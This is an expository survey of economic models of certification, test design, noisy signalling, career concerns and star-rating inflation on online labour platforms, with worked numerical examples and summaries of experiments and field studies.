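Lizzeri's workers know exactly how good they are, but many real candidates take a test partly to find out. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a worker who privately picks a test without knowing his quality, then shows the result only if it helps him. Because the test sometimes produces no usable result, an employer who sees nothing cannot tell whether the worker had no result or hid a bad one. The employer also does not know which test the worker took.

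They prove what they call the *minimum principle*, that the worker ends up with the test that gives the lowest wage to people who show nothing. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and pass/fail tests produce a result 90% of the time. If employers expect a pass mark of 0.54, they pay 0.31 to a worker who shows nothing, and workers earn 0.5 on average. But a worker who secretly took a test with a pass mark of 0.31 would pass more often and earn 0.524 on average, so employers would be wrong to expect 0.54. The gain from switching tests disappears only when the pass mark equals the wage for showing nothing, which happens at 0.24, the same figure as in Dye's case.

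This test is too easy from an employer's point of view. Differences in wages capture about 37% of the variance in quality with a pass mark of 0.24, but would capture 62% with a pass mark of 0.54. A regulator would therefore bring pay closer to quality by imposing a minimum standard that workers would not choose themselves.

The worker has no reason to prefer a finer test, because the wage for showing nothing depends only on the results he would hide. If pass/fail tests are cheaper or more reliable, they take over the market. If the test always produced a result, the pass mark would fall to the bottom of the scale and a pass would mean nothing, as in Lizzeri's market. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than workers would choose and tests fewer of them. If some workers have private information before they take the test, those with good news choose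 harder tests in a separating equilibrium.

A certifier who sells to uninformed workers cannot rely on Lizzeri's strategy. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) considers an asset, such as a worker's labour, that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A certifier selling an exact test for 0.5 could capture the whole expected value, but only if employers expect everyone to take the test. If they expect nobody to take it, they pay an untested worker 0.5. A worker who took the test and hid a bad result would get 0.75 on average, or 0.25 after the fee, so he does not take it. At any fee below 0.25, he takes the test whatever employers expect. The certifier can guarantee itself more than 0.25 by adding noise to the test and charging the worker to disclose the score.

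### When a coarser test informs employers better

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) adds the assumption that the seller's alternative to selling also depends on quality. Suppose a worker's alternative is his current job, which is worth 80% of what he would be worth to new employers. Quality again ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and nobody knows it before the test, so an untested worker values his current job at 0.4.

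If everyone bought an exact test, employers would assume the worst of a worker without a result. He would stay where he was, so he would pay at most 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the test. If each test costs the certifier anything, it does better by charging 0.18, at which price five workers in nine buy. Enough workers then remain untested for employers to pay 0.4 to anyone who shows no result, and buyers pay more for the test because they can hide a result below 0.4. Revenue is 0.1 per worker in the market at either price, but the certifier runs fewer tests at the higher one. Employers then learn the exact quality of only a third of workers.

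Suppose a regulator makes the certifier use a coarser test, which reports the exact quality of workers at 0.8 or above and puts everyone else in a single "below 0.8" category. Economists call this design *lower censorship*. The worst result is now worth 0.4, the average quality of everyone below 0.8, so workers gain nothing by hiding it. The certifier charges 0.1, and everyone buys the test and discloses the result. Employers learn the exact quality of only a fifth of workers, yet wages now explain 49% of the variance in quality, up from 36%.

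Asseyer and Weksler see the same pattern in existing certificates. Energy Star, an American efficiency label with very few grades, covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Credit ratings have about twenty grades, and only about half of US municipal bonds are rated. These markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, reach a similar conclusion for a certifier that aims only to inform the public. When workers know their quality and certification is costly, coarser grades attract people who would otherwise go uncertified.

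### Schools that hide effort

Unlike a certifier that can test quality, a school in Spence's market sees only effort, which is easier for able students. *Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models schools of this kind that choose what to report. Each school announces a fee and a rule that turns effort into a signal. Students, who know their ability, pick a school and decide how hard to work. Employers see the school and the signal, and hire only people who have attended a school.

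In Spence's example, half the workers have ability 1 and half have ability 2. A monopoly school gives every student the same signal, however hard they work. Employers then pay everyone the average, 1.5, so the school charges 1.5, enrols everyone and takes the entire surplus. Nobody wastes effort, and employers learn nothing about ability. Camboni and colleagues compare this with business schools that do not disclose grades.

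Competition drives schools' fees to zero, and a school that hides effort loses its able students to a rival that reports it. The market moves to the Riley outcome, where less able students keep 1 and able students keep 1.5. Students gain 1.25 on average compared with the monopoly, but total surplus falls from 1.5 to 1.25 because of the wasted effort. Competition allows other equilibria, but Camboni and colleagues single this one out as the most robust.

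The monopolist reveals more if less able workers would harm an employer. Suppose they are worth −1 and able workers are worth 2, and the school wants to enrol only the able. At a fee of 1, a less able student who passed for an able one would gain 1, so the school has to demand enough effort to offset that gain. At a fee of 1.9, he would gain only 0.1, so much less effort is enough. As the fee approaches 2, employers learn who is able while students make almost no effort. This works only if students can pay the fee. If they cannot borrow enough, the school may also admit less able students to make up for the lower fee, and competition can then produce a higher total surplus than monopoly.

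### Menus of certificates

Workers often know their own quality only in part. Celik and Strausz model a seller who knows only the probability p that his good is of high quality. Buyers choose how much to buy, so information has real value. The model also applies to employers who fit a job to the worker they expect. In the main example, trading with a seller is worth p² to a buyer who knows only p, and p on average to a buyer who learns the true quality before choosing.

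If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the certifier earns 0.25 by selling everyone the same empty certificate at one price. It earns more by offering that certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and letting sellers choose what to pay. Buyers infer that a seller who paid p² has probability p, and they pay him p². He keeps nothing whichever price he chooses, so he is willing to choose the one that matches his true probability. The certifier then earns the average of p², which is 1/3.

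Testing everyone would create a surplus of 1/2, but in this example the certifier tests nobody. If it offered a real test to sellers with a low p, sellers with a high p would want that test even more, because they are more likely to do well, and the certifier would have to charge them less to keep them from switching. Celik and Strausz prove that the most profitable menu always reveals everything sellers know but restricts new information about quality. Sellers in the example are indifferent between all prices, so they have no positive reason to choose honestly and might not.

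Chopra's *Employer Competition and Certification* applies similar reasoning to applicants who partly know their own ability. Two employers pay the same but differ in prestige, and each sets a minimum expected ability for new hires. The certifier sells a menu of tests. To earn more, it makes the tests less informative than it would if it knew what each applicant believed about his ability, and it refuses to sell to some applicants. More of the remaining applicants go to the less selective employer, and the more prestigious one lowers its standard in response.

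## Noisy tests and track records, 1982 onwards

Lizzeri's certifier could measure quality exactly and chose to hide most of what it found, but many testers cannot measure quality exactly. A student may have a bad day in an exam, and an employer who sees a grade average may not know how hard the courses were. Even if the tester publishes every mark, employers can only estimate the worker's ability. More results improve the estimate, but whether employers ever learn a worker's ability depends on whether that ability stays the same.

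### What one noisy result can prove

The first signalling model with noise was Mirman and Matthews (1983), *Equilibrium Limit Pricing*, in which an established firm knows more about its industry than a rival considering entry. The firm chooses its output, demand then rises or falls at random, and the rival sees only the resulting price. A low price may come from high output or from weak demand, so the rival learns something from it but cannot be sure what the firm knows.

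Employers face the same problem if they see a worker's effort with error. Suppose able workers put in effort a, less able workers put in a smaller effort b, and employers see a result s equal to effort plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the worker is able:

odds after = odds before × exp[(a − b)(s − m)/σ²],

where m is the midpoint between a and b. Let a be 55, b be 42.5 and σ be 5, and let one worker in three be able. A result of 45 leaves a 7% chance that the worker is able, a result of 55 raises it to 92%, and a result of 60 raises it to 99.3%. No result takes it to 0 or 100%, because with normal noise any effort can produce any result. Even when able and less able workers choose different efforts, employers do not learn for certain who is who.

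With noise, every result can occur, so the modeler doesn't have to choose beliefs about unexpected behaviour, as Spence's model requires. Mirman and Matthews found that the equilibrium can then be unique and that it depends on the rival's prior beliefs, whereas Spence's separating standards do not depend on prior beliefs.

Carlsson and Dasgupta (1997), in *Noise-proof equilibria in two-action signaling games*, used noise to choose between the equilibria of signalling games in which the receiver observes the signal exactly. The receiver has two options, such as hiring and rejecting, and they asked which equilibria survive if he perceives the signal with a tiny error. A continuum of equilibria passes a standard test of plausibility, but often only one survives the error.

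### Laboratory tests

The efforts of 42.5 and 55 are the predictions for one treatment in an experiment by Jeitschko and Normann (2011), *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*. They had 160 people play 40 rounds each as workers and personnel managers, with a new random partner every round and a change of role every five rounds. The computer gave each worker a type, 40 or 50, which was the effort that suited them best. Workers lost d²/2 points for choosing an effort d units away from their type and earned 100 for getting the job. Managers earned 100 for hiring a type-50 worker or rejecting a type-40 one. Some managers saw the worker's effort exactly, and others saw it with noise of standard deviation 5.

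Without noise, a worker of type 40 would go at most 14.1 units above his preferred effort, because the loss from that much extra effort, 14.1²/2, is about 100. If only a third of workers are able, the able ones should therefore distinguish themselves by choosing 54.1. If two-thirds are able, a manager who cannot tell workers apart hires everyone, so both types should choose 50. With noise, both types should always exceed their preferred effort, since a small increase above it barely lowers their payoff and improves their chances of being hired.

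| Share of able workers | Manager sees effort | Less able: predicted | Less able: actual | Able: predicted | Able: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | exactly | 40.0 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 51.6 |
| One-third | with noise | 42.5 | 45.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| Two-thirds | exactly | 50.0 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Two-thirds | with noise | 48.0 | 45.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |

The actual efforts are averages from the second half of the experiment, after subjects had learned the game. They never fully settled on the predictions, but where able workers were common, noise widened the gap between the two types as expected, from 4.0 units to 5.8, against predictions of 0 and 6. Less able workers always strained more than able ones, whereas the theory predicts that the rarer type strains more. But each type did strain more when it was rare than when it was common. Overall, behaviour was closer to the theory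 with noise than without it. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that this is because noise in the model resembles the mistakes that people make anyway.

In *Noisy signaling*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) added varying amounts of noise to a game closer to Spence's, in which effort is pure waste. An earlier version, *Noisy signaling* (2009), predicts that when the receiver starts out pessimistic, a separating equilibrium exists if there is a moderate or large amount of noise but not if there is only a little.

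To see why, suppose the noise is tiny, able workers put in 1 unit of effort and the others put in none. A result of 0.6 is then much more likely to come from an able worker, so employers would accept it. Able workers would cut their effort to just over 0.6, employers would start to accept 0.4, and so on until the effort required was low enough for less able workers to copy. In Spence's market, where employers observe effort exactly, they could prevent this by assuming that anyone with 0.6 units was less able. With noise they cannot, because Bayes' rule determines what they must believe.

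The subjects still separated when noise was low. As noise increased, pooling became more common, and the high-quality senders who still tried to stand out spent more on their signals.

### Grades alongside education

Employers often see a worker's grade as well as their education. In 2014 Brendan Daley and Brett Green added a noisy grade to Spence's market, one that tends to be higher for abler workers. They found that workers no longer fully separate if the grade is informative enough compared with the difference between their costs of education.

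Adding the 80% test from the first section to Spence's two-type market illustrates the reasoning. In the Riley outcome, able workers get 1 unit of education, and employers ignore the test because they can already infer ability from education. Now suppose a worker stops slightly short, at 1 − d. This saves him d/2 if he is able and d if he is not.

Employers cannot be sure of his ability, so they look at his grade. If they thought there was a small chance x that he had ability 1, his expected wage would fall by about x if he were able and by about 3.25x if he were not, since a less able worker is more likely to get a low grade. An able worker would gain from stopping short whenever x is below 0.5d, and a less able one only when x is below 0.31d. Under D1, employers conclude that the worker is able and pay him 2. Every able worker then wants to stop short, and separation fails. If the test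 were right less than about 72% of the time, the less able worker would gain from stopping short for a wider range of x than the able one, and separation would survive.

If half the workers are able, then in the outcome that passes D1, all able workers get 0.53 units of education. About a third of the less able get the same amount, and the rest get none. Three-quarters of the workers with 0.53 units are therefore able, and employers rely on the grade to judge them. Able workers keep 1.56 on average instead of 1.5, and less able workers still keep 1.

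Once able workers make up more than three-quarters of the market, nobody gets any education. If 90% of workers are able, the able earn 1.92 on average and the others earn 1.75. As the share of able workers approaches 100%, their average pay rises smoothly to 2. The noisy grade removes the jump that troubled Kreps and Sobel in their example of warranties for used cars.

### When a more precise test selects worse workers

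*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* shows that employers may not always want better tests, because a better test changes who tries to pass it. This can hold even if an informative grade can replace effort as a signal.

In a simplified version of one of its examples, applicants' abilities are spread evenly from 5 to 15. An employer gains θ − 11 by hiring a worker of ability θ, so anyone below 11 is unqualified, and hiring everyone would lose 1 per applicant on average. Getting the job is worth 1 to a worker, and preparing for the test costs him 8/θ. The test reports whether he prepared and is right with probability a. The employer hires everyone who passes. Preparing raises a worker's chance of passing from 1 − a to a, so he prepares if his ability is at least 8/(2a − 1).

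| Test accuracy | Lowest ability that prepares | Unqualified share of those hired | Employer's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.3 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 85% | 11.4 | 23% | 0.40 |
| 90% | 10 | 28% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 8.9 | 37% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 8 | 43% | 0.35 |

With a more accurate test, fewer unprepared workers pass by luck and fewer prepared workers fail by bad luck. More workers also find it worthwhile to prepare. When accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, most of these additional workers are qualified. When it rises above 90%, all of them have abilities below 10. Few workers pass or fail by luck at that point, so the direct benefits of further accuracy are small and the employer loses overall.

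In the full model, a worker chooses any amount of effort e at a cost of e/θ. The employer sees e plus noise and then sets a standard for the result. Extra effort helps a worker most when his expected result is close to the standard and hardly at all when it is far below. He therefore either makes no effort or aims slightly above the standard to allow for bad luck. The employer lowers the standard until he expects no gain from hiring a worker who only just meets it.

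With an almost exact test, everyone of ability 7.8 or more then makes the effort. The employer hires 72% of applicants, and 45% of those he hires are unqualified. He gains 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.8 per applicant if he hired only the qualified. Another equilibrium always exists, in which nobody makes the effort and the employer rejects everyone.

The employer could avoid the loss by announcing a standard of 11 and keeping to it. Meeting it would require effort of 11/θ, which is more than the job is worth to anyone with θ below 11. But once only qualified workers were trying to meet the standard, the employer would be tempted to accept a result of 10.5, since it could only come from a qualified worker who had been unlucky. Workers who foresee this aim lower, and unqualified workers then try too. *Pitfall of Precision* proves that if the employer can commit to a standard, he sets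 it high enough to deter every unqualified worker, and greater precision then always benefits him.

Competition can have a similar effect. If two candidates apply for one job, the employer picks the one with the better result, so he has no standard to lower. Committing to a less precise test also helps, but less than committing to a standard does. If he can choose the test in secret, he always picks the most precise one. Workers expect this, so he cannot avoid the loss.

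The loss depends on the employer making a yes-or-no decision. When pay rises smoothly with expected ability, as in Spence's market, greater precision can make every worker try harder without drawing in a new group. In the paper's example of such a market, each worker raises his result by the same amount, employers allow for this, and they always learn more from a more precise test.

The same reasoning applies to discrimination. Suppose two groups have the same mix of abilities, but one faces a noisier test, perhaps because of a language barrier. When tests are already precise, employers approve fewer members of that group. But an employer choosing in advance which group to invite would prefer the group with the noisier test, because fewer of its unqualified members would try to pass.

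### Proving ability over several years

In Spence's model a worker chooses his education once, but a real degree takes years, and employers can make him an offer at any time. If only able workers enrolled, employers could hire them on the first day of term, and less able workers would then enrol for a day too. *Only Time Will Tell* (Starkov, 2022) traces this objection to a 1987 article by Anat Admati and Motty Perry. A worker who cannot commit to finishing his degree may therefore be unable to prove his ability by enrolling.

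Starkov shows that employers can still learn something from how long students stay. In each period, students of the lowest ability choose at random whether to leave, while everyone else stays. The longer a student stays, the less likely he is to have the lowest ability. With a finite number of ability levels, this is all employers can learn from costly choices. If abilities are 1, 2 and 3, they may eventually rule out ability 1 but never distinguish 2 from 3. The result assumes that employers never reconsider an ability level they have ruled out, and it need not hold when ability can take any value in a range.

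### Learning from a track record

Once a worker has a job, employers can judge him by what he produces. Bengt Holmström proposed the standard model of this in an essay of 1982, which a journal reprinted in 1999. Hörner and Lambert (2020), in *Motivational Ratings*, restate it in a simple form. In each period, a worker produces

X = θ + A + ε,

where θ is his ability, A his effort and ε a random error with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. His ability comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of Σ. Unlike in Spence's market, nobody knows θ at the start, including the worker. Employers do not see effort either, but in equilibrium they predict it correctly and subtract it from output.

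What remains is a series of noisy measurements of ability. After t periods, the employers' best estimate of θ is

(sum of output minus expected effort) / (t + 1/Σ).

This is a weighted average of the mean ability, 0, and the worker's average result. The weight on the mean is 1/Σ, the precision of employers' initial belief, and the weight on the average result is t, the combined precision of the t measurements. If Σ is 1, a single measurement is as precise as the initial belief, and the worker's average result gets t/(t + 1) of the total weight.

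Consider workers whose ability is one unit above the mean. Their pay for ability depends on how many results employers have seen.

| Results seen | Average pay above the mean | Standard deviation of pay among these workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

After one result, employers attribute half of its distance from the mean to luck, so workers above the mean earn on average only half of what their extra ability is worth, and workers below the mean are overpaid correspondingly. As the record grows, chance matters less and average pay approaches true ability. Average pay never reaches true ability in a finite career, so a track record fully reveals fixed ability only in the limit.

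### Working to look able

The worker does not know his own ability, but he wants employers to think it is high, so he works harder to raise his output. Each extra unit of output raises their estimate of his ability in every later period. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so on average he does not fool them. But if he slacked, they would take his low output for low ability.

Holmström called these incentives *career concerns*. They fade as employers learn how able the worker is, and disappear once employers are sure. Suppose a career lasts ten periods, Σ is 1, effort A costs A²/2 and the worker values future pay as much as present pay. His effort is 1.93 in the first period, 0.65 in the fifth, 0.1 in the ninth and 0 in the last. The efficient effort is 1 in every period, so he works too hard early in his career and too little later.

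Ability can also change, as when a worker's skills become outdated. Hörner and Lambert assume that it drifts at random while tending to return to the average. Old results therefore become less relevant over time, and employers' knowledge settles at a level short of certainty. In this model, employers should discount old results at the rate κ = √(1 + γ²/σ²), where γ is the size of the random changes in ability and σ is the noise in output. Once their knowledge settles, employers can explain a share (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the variance in ability.

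If κ is 4, the share is 60%. A worker whose ability is currently one unit above the mean then earns on average only 0.6 units above it, even if employers have watched him for decades. κ is finite whenever output contains noise, so employers never fully learn an ability that keeps changing.

### A rating that motivates

In Holmström's market, employers see the worker's output directly. Hörner and Lambert instead suppose that a rater sees it and gives employers only a rating. As before, the rater announces the rating rule in advance, but now he wants the worker to put in as much effort as possible.

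Publishing everything can remove the incentive to work. Suppose the rater has two measurements, one that depends only on effort and one that depends only on ability. If employers see both, they use only the ability measurement to set future pay, so the worker makes no effort. If the rater publishes a single mixture of the two, employers cannot separate them, and higher effort raises their estimate of the worker's ability. With Σ = 1, the mixture that maximises effort puts a weight of 59% on the effort measurement. Employers learn less about ability from this mixture than from the ability measurement alone. A worker whose ability is one unit above the mean earns 0.25 more than average under the mixture, compared with 0.5 more under the ability measurement.

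A rater who sees only output can combine results from different periods into one rating. Employers estimating a fixed ability should give every result the same weight. But a worker who discounts the future cares little about how today's work will affect a distant rating. Suppose a worker has a three-period career and values next period's pay at half of today's. With Σ = 1, the rating before the last period should give a weight of 27% to the first period's output and 73% to the second's. With Σ = 5, the first period's weight becomes −24%, so good early work lowers his later rating. Hörner and Lambert compare this with the common practice of judging managers against their own results from the previous year.

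When ability keeps changing and the career never ends, the best rating gives output produced t units of time ago the weight

e^(−κt) + √r × [(1 − √r)/(κ − √r)] × e^(−rt),

where r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future. The rating is therefore the sum of two processes. The one that fades at rate κ is the rater's best estimate of ability. The other, which Hörner and Lambert call the *incentive state*, fades at the worker's own discount rate. For a patient worker, with r below 1, the incentive state adds to the rating and keeps old achievements in it for longer. For an impatient worker it may be negative, so that the rating rises sharply after good work and then falls back.

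The rating differs from the best estimate of ability because effort depends on two things multiplied together. The first is how closely the rating follows ability, which determines how much employers respond to it. The second is how strongly and how soon the rating responds to effort. The best estimate maximises only the first. Changing its weights slightly barely reduces accuracy but can give the worker a noticeably stronger incentive.

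When κ = 4 and r = 3, good work raises a worker's rating for about 0.6 units of time and lowers it afterwards. With a quadratic cost of effort, he works about 8% harder than if employers saw all his output, but employers can explain only 56% of the variance in ability instead of 60%. The best estimate of ability is also the best rating only if r is exactly 1.

Because of the incentive state, two workers whom the rater considers equally able can get different ratings if they did their good work at different times. Employers do not know the rater's estimates of ability, so they pay according to the rating. Wages are correct on average but less closely tied to ability than the rater's knowledge would allow.

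Hörner and Lambert also prove that adding random noise to a rating only reduces effort in their model, so a rater should add it only if workers are working too hard. Their rating has some support outside the labour market. Credit ratings depend on a borrower's history as well as the current grade, and a model that mixes two processes fits them better than one that ignores history. This does not show that agencies design ratings to encourage effort, and Hörner and Lambert's model assumes a rater who serves the public interest and keeps to his rule.

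### Using colleagues' results

Employers can also judge a worker by his colleagues' results. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) considers colleagues whose abilities are related because the same firm selected and trained them. A colleague's strong result suggests that the whole group is talented, which raises employers' opinion of the worker. But it also suggests that the worker's own good result came from talent rather than effort. A firm that wants to encourage effort has to weigh these two effects.

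Suppose two workers have abilities with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and each produces one result with a noise variance of 0.25. Effort A again costs A²/2. The table compares what happens when a worker's future employers see both results, only his own, or the rating that maximises his effort.

| Employers see | Weight on his own result | Weight on his colleague's | Effort | Pay premium for one extra unit of ability |
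|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 0.76 | +0.10 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Only his own result | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The best rating for effort | 0.82 | −0.13 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Employers learn the most about a worker's ability when they see both his result and his colleague's. This also motivates him the least, because employers can learn about him from his colleague's result, so his own affects his pay less. The rating that motivates the most effort marks him down when his colleague does well, and it reveals the least about his ability.

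The weight on the colleague's result turns positive when results are noisier. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 0.25, the best rating would give it a weight of 0.03. Yildirim proves that, as long as the noise in different workers' results is unrelated, the sign depends only on whether a worker's result contains more noise than information about ability. If it does, the rating should reward him for his colleagues' success. If colleagues also share luck, for example because they work in the same conditions, comparing them becomes more useful and the rating should penalise him more for their success.

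These ratings work only if they are confidential, so that each worker's future employers see his rating but not his colleague's. If employers saw both ratings, they could solve two equations to work out both results, and each worker's effort would return to 0.76. Public ratings never produce more effort than the best confidential ones, so the firm prefers confidentiality. Workers prefer public ratings because their average pay is the same either way and they work less.

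If effort costs all workers the same, the best public rating publishes every result. If the cost differs, a firm may want to hide some results to motivate the workers who respond most. In one of Yildirim's examples, one worker's cost of effort is one-ninth that of each of the other two. When the three workers' abilities are correlated at 0.4, the firm publishes all the results. At 0.6, it publishes a score made up almost entirely of the first worker's result, along with the difference between the other two workers' results.

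Employers then learn more about the first worker than they would from his best confidential rating, but roughly half as much about each of the others. Public ratings therefore do not necessarily reveal more about every worker.

Firms differ in how they use colleagues' results to rate an employee. Adobe and Microsoft stopped ranking employees against each other by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such comparisons since 2022. In Yildirim's model, either choice could be right, depending on how noisy individual results are, but the evidence from these firms is anecdotal.

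A 2017 study of Colombia by MacLeod and colleagues, cited by Yildirim, provides better evidence that employers judge people by their peers. Employers there paid more to graduates of colleges whose students had high average admission scores. After the country introduced an exit exam that measured each graduate's skill, the premium for attending such a college fell and the premium for a graduate's own score rose.

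## Star ratings on online platforms, 2000 onwards

Employers in Holmström's market see what a worker produces, but a client who hires a stranger online sees only what earlier customers reported. Marketplaces such as eBay, and later Uber, Airbnb and the freelance platforms, build their ratings from these reports. The reports form a track record, but customers choose what goes into it and may have reasons not to write what they think.

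### From customers' reports to a score

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes how one large online labour market calculates workers' scores. After each job, the employer gives the worker one to five stars on six criteria. Skills and quality of work count for 20% each, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation for 15% each. A worker with full marks except a 4 for availability and a 3 for punctuality gets 4.55 for the job. The platform then averages the worker's jobs, weighted by their value in dollars. A worker who earned 4.55 on a $900 job and 1 on a $100 job would have a score of about 4.2.

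Employers and workers have 14 days to rate each other, and the platform publishes both ratings at the same time so that neither side can retaliate for a bad rating by giving one. About 82% of employers leave a rating.

A simple model by Filippas and colleagues shows how such a score can stop separating good workers from bad. Half the workers are good and do satisfactory work on 80% of jobs, while the other half do so on 20%. A satisfactory job is worth 1 to the employer and any other job is worth 0, so a worker's quality is 0.8 or 0.2. Employers always give a good report after satisfactory work, but only some give a bad report after unsatisfactory work. The next employer sees only the latest report and bases the worker's pay on it.

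| Employers who report bad work honestly | Workers with a good report | Wage after a good report | Wage after a bad report | Interim wage, quality 0.8 | Interim wage, quality 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Even though employers take lenient reporting into account, good workers lose almost all of their advantage, because a good report no longer distinguishes them from most other workers.

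A longer record helps employers tell good workers from bad ones, but accuracy improves slowly. When only 20% of employers are honest, a good worker gets a bad report on 4% of jobs and a bad worker on 16%. An employer who reads 25 reports on each worker can then classify about 86% of workers correctly. If all employers were honest, three reports per worker would be enough to classify 90% correctly.

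How well ratings reveal ability depends on how often customers hold back and how many reports a worker collects. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, calibrated a model to eBay and found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type is above 95%. But many freelancers never complete 25 jobs, and a client who looks only at a rounded average learns less than one who reads the whole history.

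### Reputation inflation

In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating of a finished job rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect 5 rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces: a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a rental market for a durable good and a market for local services.

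Higher scores could mean that workers improved or that unsuitable ones left. To separate these explanations from *reputation inflation*, meaning higher ratings from customers who are no more satisfied, Filippas and colleagues found two other measures of satisfaction that were less likely to inflate.

One online platform began asking employers for a private opinion of each worker that workers and other employers would not see. About 15% of employers said that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave the worker 4 stars or more. Hardly any employers gave a good opinion in private and a low rating in public. Between June 2014 and February 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, widening the gap between them by 3.5 percentage points.

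For the other measure, Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose from an average of 3.96 at the start of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 from the comments at the end. Inflation therefore accounts for 0.61 of the 0.90 increase, or 68%. When the program is trained on comments from a later period, the estimate falls to 57%.

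The same pattern appears without any program. Employers who wrote "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The true share of inflation is higher than these estimates if employers also became freer with written praise, and would be lower if they had become more reserved. The gap between words and stars did not seem to come from a change in who left comments.

### Why customers are generous

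In the model, an employer who has received bad work gains a small benefit b from reporting it truthfully but bears a share c of the harm that a bad report does to the worker, perhaps because he dreads an angry message or feels guilty. The harm is the difference between the worker's wages after a good report and after a bad one.

Suppose b is 0.04 and c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across employers. If everyone were honest, a bad report would harm the worker by 0.36, so only the 11% of employers with c below 0.04/0.36 would be willing to give one. As the others switch to good reports, a good report becomes worth less, so a bad report does less harm. The market settles where that harm is 0.20 and 20% of employers are honest, as in the last row of the table.

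The basic model explains why ratings are high, and why they rise quickly at first and then level off. But it predicts that a bad report hurts less as ratings inflate, while Filippas and colleagues believe that in practice it hurts more. They get that result by adding disasters that only bad workers cause and that employers always report. As employers grow lenient about ordinary failures, a larger share of bad reports concern disasters, so each one is stronger evidence that the worker is bad. This version fits research on eBay, where a seller's first negative report cut his weekly sales growth from 5% to −8%.

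A policy change made it possible to test the guilt explanation. In March 2015 the platform began publishing averages of the private scores on workers' profiles. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so workers could not tell who had given which. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore had no reason to change how they rated. Yet private scores began to rise at once, while the written comments hardly changed. The gap between them widened by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, a small change, but one that appeared when the same employers were compared before and after the policy. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to harm a worker's prospects, but concede that workers may also have started to tell employers how much the private score mattered.

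They also measured how much of the variation in ratings within each quarter depended on who the worker was. The share that did not, which they attribute to noise, grew from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016. This measure is rough because it assumes that the true spread of quality stayed the same. It also depends on the number of jobs per worker. If each worker had only two ratings, differences between workers would seem to explain half the variation even if ratings were pure luck, so part of the increase could reflect workers doing more jobs.

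### Changing the question

Customers may find it easy to give 5 stars because 5 stars has come to mean "acceptable". Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether more specific answer options would change this. They analysed a 90-day randomized trial on a large online labour market in the summer of 2018, in which almost 67,000 clients submitted feedback. Six groups, each with 15% of clients, saw one extra optional question on the usual form, and a control group saw only the usual form. Five of the groups could choose from six verbal answers, two negative, one neutral and three positive. The sixth could choose a number from 0 to 5.

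| Extra question | Highest answer | Average response (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Compared with your expectations | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |
| Compared with others you have hired | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| The same, with a note that the answer will not affect the freelancer's score | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.78 |
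| The same, with answers in random order | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.46 |

Clients who rated with numbers gave the top mark 80.6% of the time. On the scales that used words, clients chose the top answer at most 35.8% of the time. The numeric and adjective groups saw the same question wording, so the difference between their ratings comes from the answer options alone.

More varied answers are useful only if they reflect differences in quality, so Garg and Johari checked whether clients later rehired the same freelancer. They used the first rating from each of about 125,000 client-freelancer pairs. Freelancers rated 5 on the numeric scale were 1.18 times as likely as average to get another job from the client, while those rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. Clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5 on the numeric scale, so it worked much like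 a pass/fail test. On the verbal scales, rehiring declined more gradually across answers.

As a second check, Garg and Johari estimated each freelancer's quality from the ratings that clients in the other groups gave. Asking clients to compare a freelancer with other hires separated high from medium quality better than asking for a number did. The quality estimates are noisy because many rest on about three ratings. Garg and Johari also simulated how quickly each scale would let a platform rank its freelancers correctly, and found that the wording of the answers mattered much more than the points assigned to each.

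Average answers did not rise during the 90 days, whereas ratings rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months after the same market introduced its numeric system in 2007. But clients who rated many freelancers did become more generous, by up to a full point over 100 ratings.

The trial leaves open whether clients would be as candid if their answers were published. The new answers were private and could not appear under clients' names on a freelancer's profile. Private scores in the study by Filippas and colleagues were also candid until the platform published them. Rating in words may make a generous answer feel more dishonest, but a client who knows that "Average" will lose a freelancer work might still choose "Well Above Average".

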